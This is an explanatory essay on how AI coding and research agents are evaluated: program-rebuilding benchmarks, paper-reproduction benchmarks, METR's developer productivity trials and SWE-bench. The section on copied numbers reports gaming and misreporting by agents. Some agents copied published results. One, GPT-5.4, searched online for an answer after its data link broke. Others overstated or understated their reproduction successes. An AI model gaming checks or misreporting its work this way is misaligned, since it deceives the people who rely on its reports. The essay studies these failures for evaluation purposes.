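The strict rule also makes scores fall fast as the number of tests grows. If a rebuilt program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, its chance of passing them all would be 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. With a 99.9% chance on each test, it would be about 46%. Real tests are not independent, because one bug often breaks several at once, so a perfect score is more likely than the formula implies. But a small improvement in a model can still turn many near misses into successes, so a jump in the share of solved tasks may exaggerate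 how much the model has improved.

### Why the same model scored 56% and 0%

Both benchmarks use the strict rule, so the rule alone can't explain the gap. MirrorCode is stricter in some respects, because it sets the programming language. One of its languages is Ada, which has relatively little public code. ProgramBench lets the agent choose the language, and the nine models most often chose Python.

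Program size doesn't explain it either. Half of the programs in ProgramBench have fewer than 8,635 lines, roughly half the length of gotree, and the smallest has 212, although the benchmark also includes some enormous ones, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. One of MirrorCode's developers reported that even the older Opus 4.6 had rebuilt almost every program up to gotree's size. If the conditions were otherwise equal, Opus 4.7 should have fully rebuilt at least some of the small programs in ProgramBench.

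A difference in effort is a more plausible explanation. Running Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench program and about 66 times as much for gotree. ProgramBench's six-hour limit would also have stopped the gotree run before it was half finished. Yang and colleagues argue that the limits hardly mattered, because the agents stopped on their own in 98.1% of the runs. Higher spending didn't guarantee better results either. Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per program as Opus 4.7, but passed at least 95% of the tests on only 1.6% of programs, compared with 3.0% for Opus 4.7. Still, the three models that cost the most to run were the only ones to reach 95% on any program.

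Since the agents nearly always ended their own runs before reaching the limits, raising the limits alone would probably have changed little. But the agents may not have done all they could. GPT-5.4 typically ran just 17 commands per program, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. A person who wanted the best result would have told it to keep going, as Carlini did, using a loop, with the agents that wrote the compiler. ProgramBench used a minimal scaffold with a single agent to make the comparison between models cleaner.

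The visible tests probably explain much of the difference, because the agent can use them to check whether it has finished. On MirrorCode, an agent that believes its program is complete can run the scoring tool, see that, say, 40 tests fail, and work through them, whereas on ProgramBench it has to guess which behaviour it has missed.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Take again a program with 770 tests and a 99% chance of passing each one. If the agent can see 66% of the tests and fixes every failure among them, about 262 hidden tests remain. The program then has about a 7% chance of passing them all, compared with 0.04% when all the tests are hidden. The true benefit is probably greater, because fixing a visible failure often fixes hidden ones too.

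The last difference is whether the tests are fair. ProgramBench's test writer could read the source code, so it could find behaviour that an outsider would be unlikely to discover. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 programs for this problem and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. But a critic later reported that the tests for seqtk, a tool for genetic sequences, used two undocumented commands. Another programmer found that the documentation supplied for FFmpeg was little more than a note that the real documentation was online, where the agent couldn't read it.

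One commenter estimated that about 25 of the programs have undiscoverable behaviour. Even if that is right, the models also failed on the other 175, so unfair tests can explain only part of their score of zero.

Much of the time spent building MirrorCode went into removing programs with unfair tests, and doing this for 200 programs would have been very expensive. Even without those programs, the tasks are hard for people. An engineer who attempted several by hand to check their difficulty could not recall ever getting a perfect score. A faithful copy has to reproduce the original's bugs, which sometimes meant spoiling a clean design to get the same wrong answer.

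When ProgramBench appeared, one of MirrorCode's developers suspected that ProgramBench's makers had put too little effort into eliciting the models' abilities, had set impossible tasks, or both. Later evidence partly supports both explanations. Someone could test how much each factor matters by giving ProgramBench's agents two thirds of the tests and changing nothing else. Yang and colleagues describe two variations, but these changed the programming language and internet access instead.

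The zero is therefore valid, but it covers a narrower case than the headline suggests. By the rule of three, no successes on 200 programs means that a model's success rate on similar programs is probably below 1.5% when it works alone in a simple scaffold, can't see any tests, and decides for itself when to stop. The result is poor evidence about what the same model could do for a programmer who has a good test suite and a few hundred dollars to spend.

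### The scores since then

The number of ProgramBench tasks solved stayed at zero for about a week. GPT-5.5 then solved cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters, by rewriting it entirely in Python. Yang calls cmatrix one of the easiest tasks in the set.

By September the best scores were higher but still low. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 7% for that model, third among 66 models. If the score is the share of programs fully rebuilt, which is ProgramBench's main measure, the model rebuilt 14 of the 200.

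The true figure for the model could be higher, because Anthropic's safeguards pass requests flagged as risky to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% substitution rate on ProgramBench for the earlier Claude Fable 5, so its score there may reflect Opus 4.8's performance instead. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests, but they may still flag this kind of work, because working out how a program behaves from the outside can resemble preparing to attack it.

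Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 uses ProgramBench to test long contexts and, in a separate version, to test several agents working together. Yang and colleagues had suggested the second use because their experiments couldn't show whether a team like Carlini's would do better than one agent. In May, Yang guessed that a model would reach 80% within 12 to 18 months.

MirrorCode's 56% dates from June 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure probably understates what agents can do now. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar.

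Scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard can't be added to that series, because the test has changed. The new version leaves out the ten smallest programs, uses two programming languages, and allows three attempts, each with a limit of 10 billion tokens and seven days. A new model could score below 56% on the leaderboard and still be better than Opus 4.7. The seven-day limit would also cut off a run like the longest one Epoch AI describes, in which a model worked on one large program for 19 days at a cost of $2,600.

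### Did the models remember the programs?

Contamination is a serious concern on both benchmarks because the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs, and failed on some for which it did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

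The successes on unremembered programs suggest that models don't need to recall the code, and the failures on remembered ones show that recall isn't enough. But both patterns would also appear if memory doubled a model's chance of success on every program it had seen. Famous programs tend to be larger and better remembered, so a model may fail on them because of their size even though memory helps. Measuring memory's effect would require comparing remembered and unremembered programs of similar difficulty, and 25 programs are too few to do that well.

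The screen may also miss some kinds of memorization. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the open model Olmo-3-32B that had trained on certain code with one that had not, to find cases where a model reproduces what code does without reproducing its wording. A check for matching text would not detect this, and the logic is the valuable part of a rebuilt program.

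Requiring the agent to use a different programming language from the original also rules out word-for-word copying. When Yang and colleagues did this, the scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the rest barely changed. If the models' partial successes had come mainly from copied text, all the scores should have fallen. However, a model can reuse a remembered design in another language, as Lattner thinks Claude did with GCC and LLVM.

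Press (2026), who co-wrote ProgramBench, argues more simply that models can't have memorized the answers because they scored close to zero at first. This is unconvincing because the benchmark gives no credit for partial success. A model that remembered most of a program but got one detail wrong would also score zero.

The first solved task was cmatrix. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), an independent rerun of three tasks, gave it to DeepSeek V4 Flash four times. The model's programs passed 81%, 99%, 99% and 99% of the tests. In one of the four, it put the names of cmatrix's original authors at the top of the code. It had no way to look the names up, so it had evidently remembered something about the source. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* also suggests that the tests are too easy because a screen animation is hard to test, so memory and easy tests may both explain the high scores.

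MirrorCode keeps three of its programs private, which stops companies from training on those tasks, but models could still have trained on the programs' code if it was already public. Epoch AI expects the ability it measured to carry over to programs the models have never seen. That is plausible, since models succeeded without signs of having memorized the code, but a direct test would need a collection of programs whose code has never been published, similar to First Proof's collection of unpublished proofs.

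### Long trials on real tasks

Some researchers think better benchmarks will not solve these problems. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can understate what AI can do in practice when they allow only small budgets and short runs. They argue that benchmarks can also overstate it, because they favour tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train a model to do.

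The two program-rebuilding benchmarks show both errors. ProgramBench reported zero for a model that nearly rebuilt gotree when it had more help and more time. But an agent on either benchmark also has a perfect specification, because it can run the original program to check anything the new one should do. Few customers can supply that. They describe what they want vaguely, change their minds, and sometimes don't know what they want until they see a first version. A score of 56% doesn't show how an agent would cope with this.

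Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a long, messy real-world task and closely study a few attempts. They have started a project called CRUX to run these evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one manual intervention, which the researchers consider avoidable.

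This task would have been hard to include in a benchmark because Apple decides whether to accept an app, and its review can't be copied into a sandbox and run a thousand times. The run would also have failed a benchmark that required full autonomy, because of the one intervention. A written account shows that the agent did nearly all the work and where it got stuck, so readers can judge how much the help mattered.

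Kapoor and colleagues think such trials are mainly useful as early warning. For that purpose one success is enough, as it was with the compiler. If an agent can publish an app with almost no help today, app stores may soon receive very large numbers of such apps, and it would be unwise to wait for a success rate before preparing. Researchers who choose the task and commit to publishing the outcome before the trial begins also avoid much of the selection effect that makes company announcements hard to interpret.

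### What only a fixed set can measure

Yang agrees that single projects such as Carlini's can teach researchers a lot. But the conditions of one project don't necessarily transfer to another. In the Snorkel AI interview, Yang argues that researchers need a large, fixed set of tasks to get statistical power and compare models fairly, and that other people must be able to repeat the test.

One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that has published an app once could therefore still fail nine times in ten. The 7% that Vals AI reported on ProgramBench has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the best models have moved clearly above zero since May. A series of app-building trials could not show such a change, because the researchers, the app and Apple's rules would differ each time.

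A fixed set of tasks also makes a bad result harder to explain away. If an agent fails in an open-world trial, its developer can blame the choice of task or the way the researchers ran it. Those excuses are less convincing when the agent fails on 93% of 200 tasks and other models solve more of them under identical rules. The people who run an open-world trial also decide which interventions were "avoidable", so two careful teams could disagree about whether the same run succeeded.

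A benchmark can address the complaint about small budgets. Epoch AI notes that many programming benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per attempt, even on tasks that would take a person weeks, and it designed MirrorCode to avoid this. Neat specifications are a much harder problem to fix, because automatic scoring needs a right answer that a computer can check, and real jobs often don't have one.

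The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and colleagues describe their trials as a complement to benchmarks, which they still consider important. Yang advises researchers to pick one task and read the full record of what the agent did, and points out that even a score of 80% would not be fully satisfying if every program were a single huge Python file. Neither benchmark's tests check whether a maintainer would accept such code.

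Longer tasks also erode the statistical advantage of fixed sets. Epoch AI's leaderboard needs 90 attempts per model, three at each of 30 tasks. That would cost about $22,600 at gotree's price and $234,000 at the price of the 19-day run. The 30 tasks also come from only 15 programs, since each appears in two languages. Even with the original 25 programs, the 56% rate is uncertain. If they were a random sample of similar programs, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 37% to 75%. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to either run only a few long tasks or spend too little on each of many.

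## Reproducing the results of research papers

An agent rebuilding gotree could run the original program at any point to check what its own version should do. An agent reproducing a research paper has only a written description, which may leave out details, and published numbers, which may be wrong.

People use "reproducing a paper" for at least three tasks. For example, a 2022 paper by Card and colleagues classified 140 years of American political speech about immigration as favourable, hostile or neutral. The easiest task is to run the authors' code on their data and check whether it gives the published numbers. A harder task is to write new code from the paper's description and run it on the same data. A third is to test the finding on new data, such as speeches from another country. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, call tests on new data "replication"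 and work on the original data "reproduction", but many researchers use the two words interchangeably.

Running a paper's code can show that it produced the published numbers, but not that it is correct. Rebuilding the method from the paper's description tests whether that description is complete enough to follow. Only new data can show whether the finding holds beyond the original study.

### Reclassifying 304,995 pieces of speech

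The economist Cunningham, in *Claude Code Part 14*, describes asking Claude Code to redo the immigration study with a different classifier. Card and colleagues had trained the RoBERTa model on labelled examples. Cunningham's version gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instructions but no examples. Claude Code found the study's 1.39-gigabyte package of code and data online, organised the files, wrote the Python scripts and divided 304,995 speech segments into 39 batches for GPT-4o-mini to label.

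Cunningham reports in *Claude Code 15* that the labelling cost $10.99 and the whole project took about 4.6 hours. The new labels matched the old ones for 69% of the segments and differed for the other 95,000 or so. The main finding, that Democrats and Republicans diverged sharply from the 1970s onwards, still held.

The finding survived so many changes because GPT-4o-mini usually labelled doubtful speeches "neutral", which makes both parties look milder without making either look like the other. Only about 4% of labels flipped from favourable to hostile.

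The 69% measures agreement with the original labels, not accuracy, because those labels also came from a model and may be wrong. The project was a robustness check, a test of whether the finding holds under a reasonable change of method on the same data, so it doesn't quite fit any of the three tasks. It is good evidence that an agent can do the programming for such a check, but Cunningham chose the paper and interpreted the results.

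*How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) examines a second case, in which Claude Code worked on one of Hall's own papers. The agent reproduced and extended the main results in less than an hour with very little supervision. Straus then audited the work by hand, independently of Hall. Straus and Hall concluded that Claude had done a remarkably good job, and that its small mistakes were ones a person might also have made. But Hall already knew the paper well, which makes it easier to give clear instructions and notice an implausible result.

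### Running the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce published results, using tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At its hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a particular model's accuracy. The best score was 21% in 2024, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

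In late 2025 the benchmark's maintainers tested Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold and reported 42%. Carlini, who had also run the compiler experiment, then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. He also noticed that the grader was rejecting some correct answers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the maintainers confirmed this and regraded the answers by hand, which raised the score to 95%.

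One of the grading errors came from a reasonable statistical rule. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of the next run. With three runs, this range is their average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to a single value. An agent then fails if its answer differs in the last decimal place because its computer rounds slightly differently. The maintainers accepted eight answers that the grader had marked wrong and removed a task whose dataset was no longer online.

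The score therefore more than doubled without any change to the model. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the maintainers' own scaffold than in Claude Code.

The regrading concentrated on answers marked wrong, so it could only raise the score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, also looked for answers that were right for the wrong reason. They found 20 tasks that an agent could solve without reproducing anything. In one, it could guess the label of a blue line in a graph from the plotting software's default order of colours. After they removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, the best agent still scored 100% on the resulting 39, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. Two agents also scored 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

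These scores apply to papers whose code already works. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects that CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a website where researchers share code that is already packaged to run. In some fields, more than half of attempts to reproduce computational results fail even when the original data and code are available. CORE-Bench also covers only some of a paper's results and excludes code that takes more than 45 minutes to run.

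Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial on 20 papers, which were not limited to known successes. Five of the researchers made 25 attempts with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit, while none of the attempts with GPT-5.4 did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with GPT-5.4, the agent needed no help once a person had started it. The participants were also the study's authors and knew when they were using AI, which may have influenced the result.

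At least one attempt matched the chosen number for eight of the ten machine-learning papers in the trial. One of these numbers was the 98.4% failure rate of the language model BERT-base on a simple test of negation. No attempt produced any result for a paper Carlini co-wrote on attacking image classifiers.

### Rebuilding the method from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. Each paper has a rubric, written with one of its authors, that divides the task into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 requirements at the lowest level, each graded pass or fail. Each higher requirement's score is a weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the top is the agent's result for that paper.

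Some of the lowest items cover whether the agent's code appears to implement part of the method. Others cover whether the code ran, or whether its output matches a result in the paper. Before grading, the researchers rerun the agent's program on a fresh computer, and only those results count.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini do it, at about $66 per attempt. They compared its verdicts with human ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. A perfect grader scores 1. o3-mini scored 0.83, and random guessing scored 0.49.

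In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, but 24.4% in a scaffold that stopped it from finishing early. The researchers also recruited people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, these people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because their score is the best of three attempts at each paper and they were allowed to use AI assistants.

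All these models are now far out of date, and newer scores are hard to compare with theirs. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a freely available Chinese model, but doesn't state which version of the test it took. A cheaper version grades only the code items, and o1 scored 43.4% on it. The 63.5% therefore doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 has overtaken the human researchers.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long rubric with one result per paper, chosen in advance from each of 100 papers at a 2025 conference. For SharpZO, a method for adapting image models, agents had to reproduce an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. Four agents made one attempt at each paper. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the authors had released code, data and a trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when there was no code.

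The 41% looks low compared with the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, where the agents also had the authors' code. One reason is that Salunkhe and colleagues could not afford to test Claude, GPT or Gemini models. They also checked only that the code and data were available, not that anyone could get the published number from them, so some of the results may be impossible to reproduce. In an earlier project they cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

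On average, a failed attempt used only 29% of its allowance of computing power, so the agents did not fail for lack of it. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to program the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

### Economics, physics and engineering

Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 papers in economics and political science that other researchers had reproduced. To prevent copying, a model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agents received the description, the data and the empty tables, but not the paper or its code. A program then compared the agents' numbers with those in the original tables.

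Most of the important numbers were coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and the worst got 75%. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within the original paper's margin of error. However, this agent left out about 14% of the coefficients it should have produced, and counting these as failures lowers its score for correct signs to about 78%.

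Many of the errors came from gaps in the papers. In one study, the data coded Democrats as 200, but this was missing from the paper. One agent assumed 100 and got a worse result, while another correctly assumed 200. Some of the difference between agents may therefore be luck. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the test on 20 papers, between a quarter and a third of the coefficients changed between runs by more than the original margin of error.

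The first tests in physics gave low scores. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, reported scores below 20% for the best models. On the 30 physics papers in *PRBench* (2026), the best system scored 34%, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that nearly all such results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

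*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) did test those two models, on 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics. Agents had to use each field's specialist simulation software. The graders reran every submission from scratch and scored it against a hidden rubric. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks (14%). On 71 tasks, none of the ten systems reached the threshold.

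| Test | What the agent had | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, corrected version | Working code and data | Tasks answered correctly | 100% |
| RECLAIM | Code, data and trained model | Papers with the chosen number reproduced | 41% |
| RECLAIM | No code | Papers with the chosen number reproduced | 15% |
| Kohler and colleagues' test | Methods description and data | Coefficients produced with the right sign | 91% |
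| PaperBenchX | Paper and simulation software | Average rubric score | 59% |
| PaperBenchX | Paper and simulation software | Tasks scoring above 90% | 14% |

The tests use different papers and models, so the table doesn't rank the fields by difficulty. But the last two rows describe the same attempts by the same model.

### A good rubric score without the finding

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 83%. A rubric for reproducing the paper gives 40% of the marks for writing the code, 30% for running it and 30% for matching the result. An agent programs both methods and runs every experiment, but both methods reach 80% accuracy. The agent scores 70% even though it found no sign of the improvement.

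A high pass threshold makes it less likely that a submission will pass without reproducing the paper's main claim, but it can still happen. If the item for that claim carries only 5% of the marks, a submission can fail it and still score 95%.

*PAPERBENCHX* reports a case involving an edge coupler, a component that passes light into or out of an optical chip. GPT-6 Astra received full marks for running the simulations but only 41.9% for validation, the part of the rubric that checks whether the results support the paper's claim. Such gaps were common, and of the 304 attempts (out of 930) in which the agent scored at least 80% for both building the model and running it, only 53 counted as full reproductions.

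Partial credit is still useful, because a test that counted only full reproductions would give the same score to an agent that had done nothing and one that had built a working simulation with a single wrong setting. But the average partial-credit score alone makes agents look much closer to reproducing papers than they are, so readers also need the rate of full reproductions.

### Copied numbers and unreliable graders

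Unlike most other tests, a research paper contains the answers. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them. Salunkhe and colleagues found nine attempts whose main fault was repeating a number from the authors' files.

Agents can also look for the answer online. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, a broken link left GPT-5.4 with an empty data folder. Instead of repairing the link, the agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted one of them. The submission failed only because the number came from a different experiment. If the agent had submitted the right number, a grader that compared only the final numbers would have accepted it.

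Starace and colleagues banned the websites that held the authors' code, searched the agents' logs for those sites, and disqualified 10 of 646 attempts. This search can't detect code that a model remembers from its training data.

Rerunning the agent's program on a fresh computer removes saved results, but a program that just prints the published number will print it again. The PaperBench grader could miss this because it isn't given the source code when it marks the result items, although grading the code items might reveal it. The RECLAIM grader traces each number back to the calculation that produced it, and gives a score of zero if the agent copied the number or wrote it into the program.

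An agent's own report is a poor substitute for such checks. Agents in RECLAIM reported 128 successful reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 when it had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when it had 27. A case report that relies on the agent's summary could therefore overstate or understate the agent's success.

The graders make mistakes too. RECLAIM's grader, Claude Sonnet 5, had an F1 score of 0.82 against human judgments. If it wrongly accepts about as many attempts as it wrongly rejects, around 13 of its 73 confirmed reproductions are false and it missed a similar number of real ones. The total would then be about right, but the verdict on any single paper would be much less certain.

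### When a reproduction fails

A reproduction may fail because of a flaw in the agent's work or in the paper. In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used agents to check papers from a large machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. For 23% of the papers, at least one claim appeared to be false or was in dispute.

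Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some of the teams must have made mistakes or tested the claims under different conditions, for instance on a smaller scale. So one agent's failure to reproduce a result is a reason to look more closely at the paper, but not enough to reject it.

A failure on new data is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have done everything right and the original finding may not hold. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on 39 cases from the social and behavioural sciences in which they have to find the new data themselves. Copying the published number doesn't help, but an agent could still guess whether the claim holds up. The benchmark therefore also grades the intermediate steps, with 3,128 checkpoints, or about 80 per case. In this kind of test, partial credit makes a lucky guess easier to spot, because an agent that guessed will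 have completed few of those steps.

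## Developers' impressions against measured work

Most reports about coding agents come from the people who use them. A programmer who says an agent saved a week is comparing the time the job took with an estimate of how long it would have taken without the agent. Sumner made such an estimate when he said the Bun port would have taken three engineers a year. Even a closely documented trial, such as the one in which an agent published an iPhone app, doesn't show how long a person would have taken. To check such estimates, researchers have to time similar work with and without AI.

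### The 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025, with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The tasks, which took two hours on average, were bug fixes, new features and other real work that the developers wanted to contribute to open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the average project had over a million lines of code.

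Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each task, and the developers did 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. With AI allowed, they chose their own tools, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

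Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so a fast programmer couldn't skew the result by being in only one group. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were still slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Those tasks took 34% longer on a simple average. After adjusting for the forecasts, Becker and colleagues estimated that allowing AI increased the time by 19%.

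Here is what the forecasts and the result mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, or 102 to 139 minutes in this example. Because the lower end is close to zero, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that they misjudged the effect, because their estimate of 80 minutes is far below the interval.

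The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take long, but not how AI would change the time they took. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for taking less time.

### Tools, experience and setting

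The tools were among the best at the time, but developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned that more reliable models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. The 19% slowdown is therefore not a sound basis for predicting the effect of current agents.

Another objection is that the developers lacked practice, since only 44% of the 16 had used Cursor before. Those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This is weak evidence against the objection, because both groups were very small and 50 hours may not be enough to learn a new way of working.

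The setting probably mattered more. People who have spent five years on a project know a lot about it that isn't written down, so an AI tool has less to offer them. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The developers may also have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so some of the extra time may have gone into a more thorough version of the task, though the evidence for this is mixed. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten.

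### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random when they could use AI.

This time, many developers didn't want to give up AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

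Another developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer has two such tasks and eight others that take two hours either way. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

| Trial | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
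|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the measurements alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the trial understates the saving because the most enthusiastic developers and the most suitable tasks were missing. Other problems were that developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and that one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

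An outside reanalysis gives some support to METR's explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a substantial saving. Developers could apparently tell to some extent which tasks suited AI, so including the tasks they held back would probably have raised the estimated saving.

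### Newer measurements and newer impressions

A trial can avoid this problem by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Carlini's compiler, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

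This is the newest measured estimate, but it compares one model with another, so it can't show how much time either saves over working by hand. It also covers only one task, whose exact measure of success makes it easier for an agent to tell whether a change has helped.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are much higher than anything METR has measured by comparing work with and without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That would cut the time for a task by 67%, compared with 18% and 4% in the second trial. The trial may account for some of the gap, since it is older than the survey and probably underestimates the saving. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply.

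The respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become. The answers to the two questions differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data in a tenth of the usual time, but the display might add little to the project.

METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and is confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may be better informed or may have overcorrected.

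### Patches that pass the tests

An automatic score doesn't depend on anyone's impression. For about two years, companies usually tested programming agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. The agent receives a description of a real bug or request and the code from before a person resolved it. It then writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests for the fix and doesn't break any tests that passed before.

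A patch that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automatic ones, and about half of the passing patches were not good enough to accept.

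Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere or didn't properly fix the problem.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after getting comments. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap for current models may be quite different.

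### Unfair tests and remembered answers

The tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

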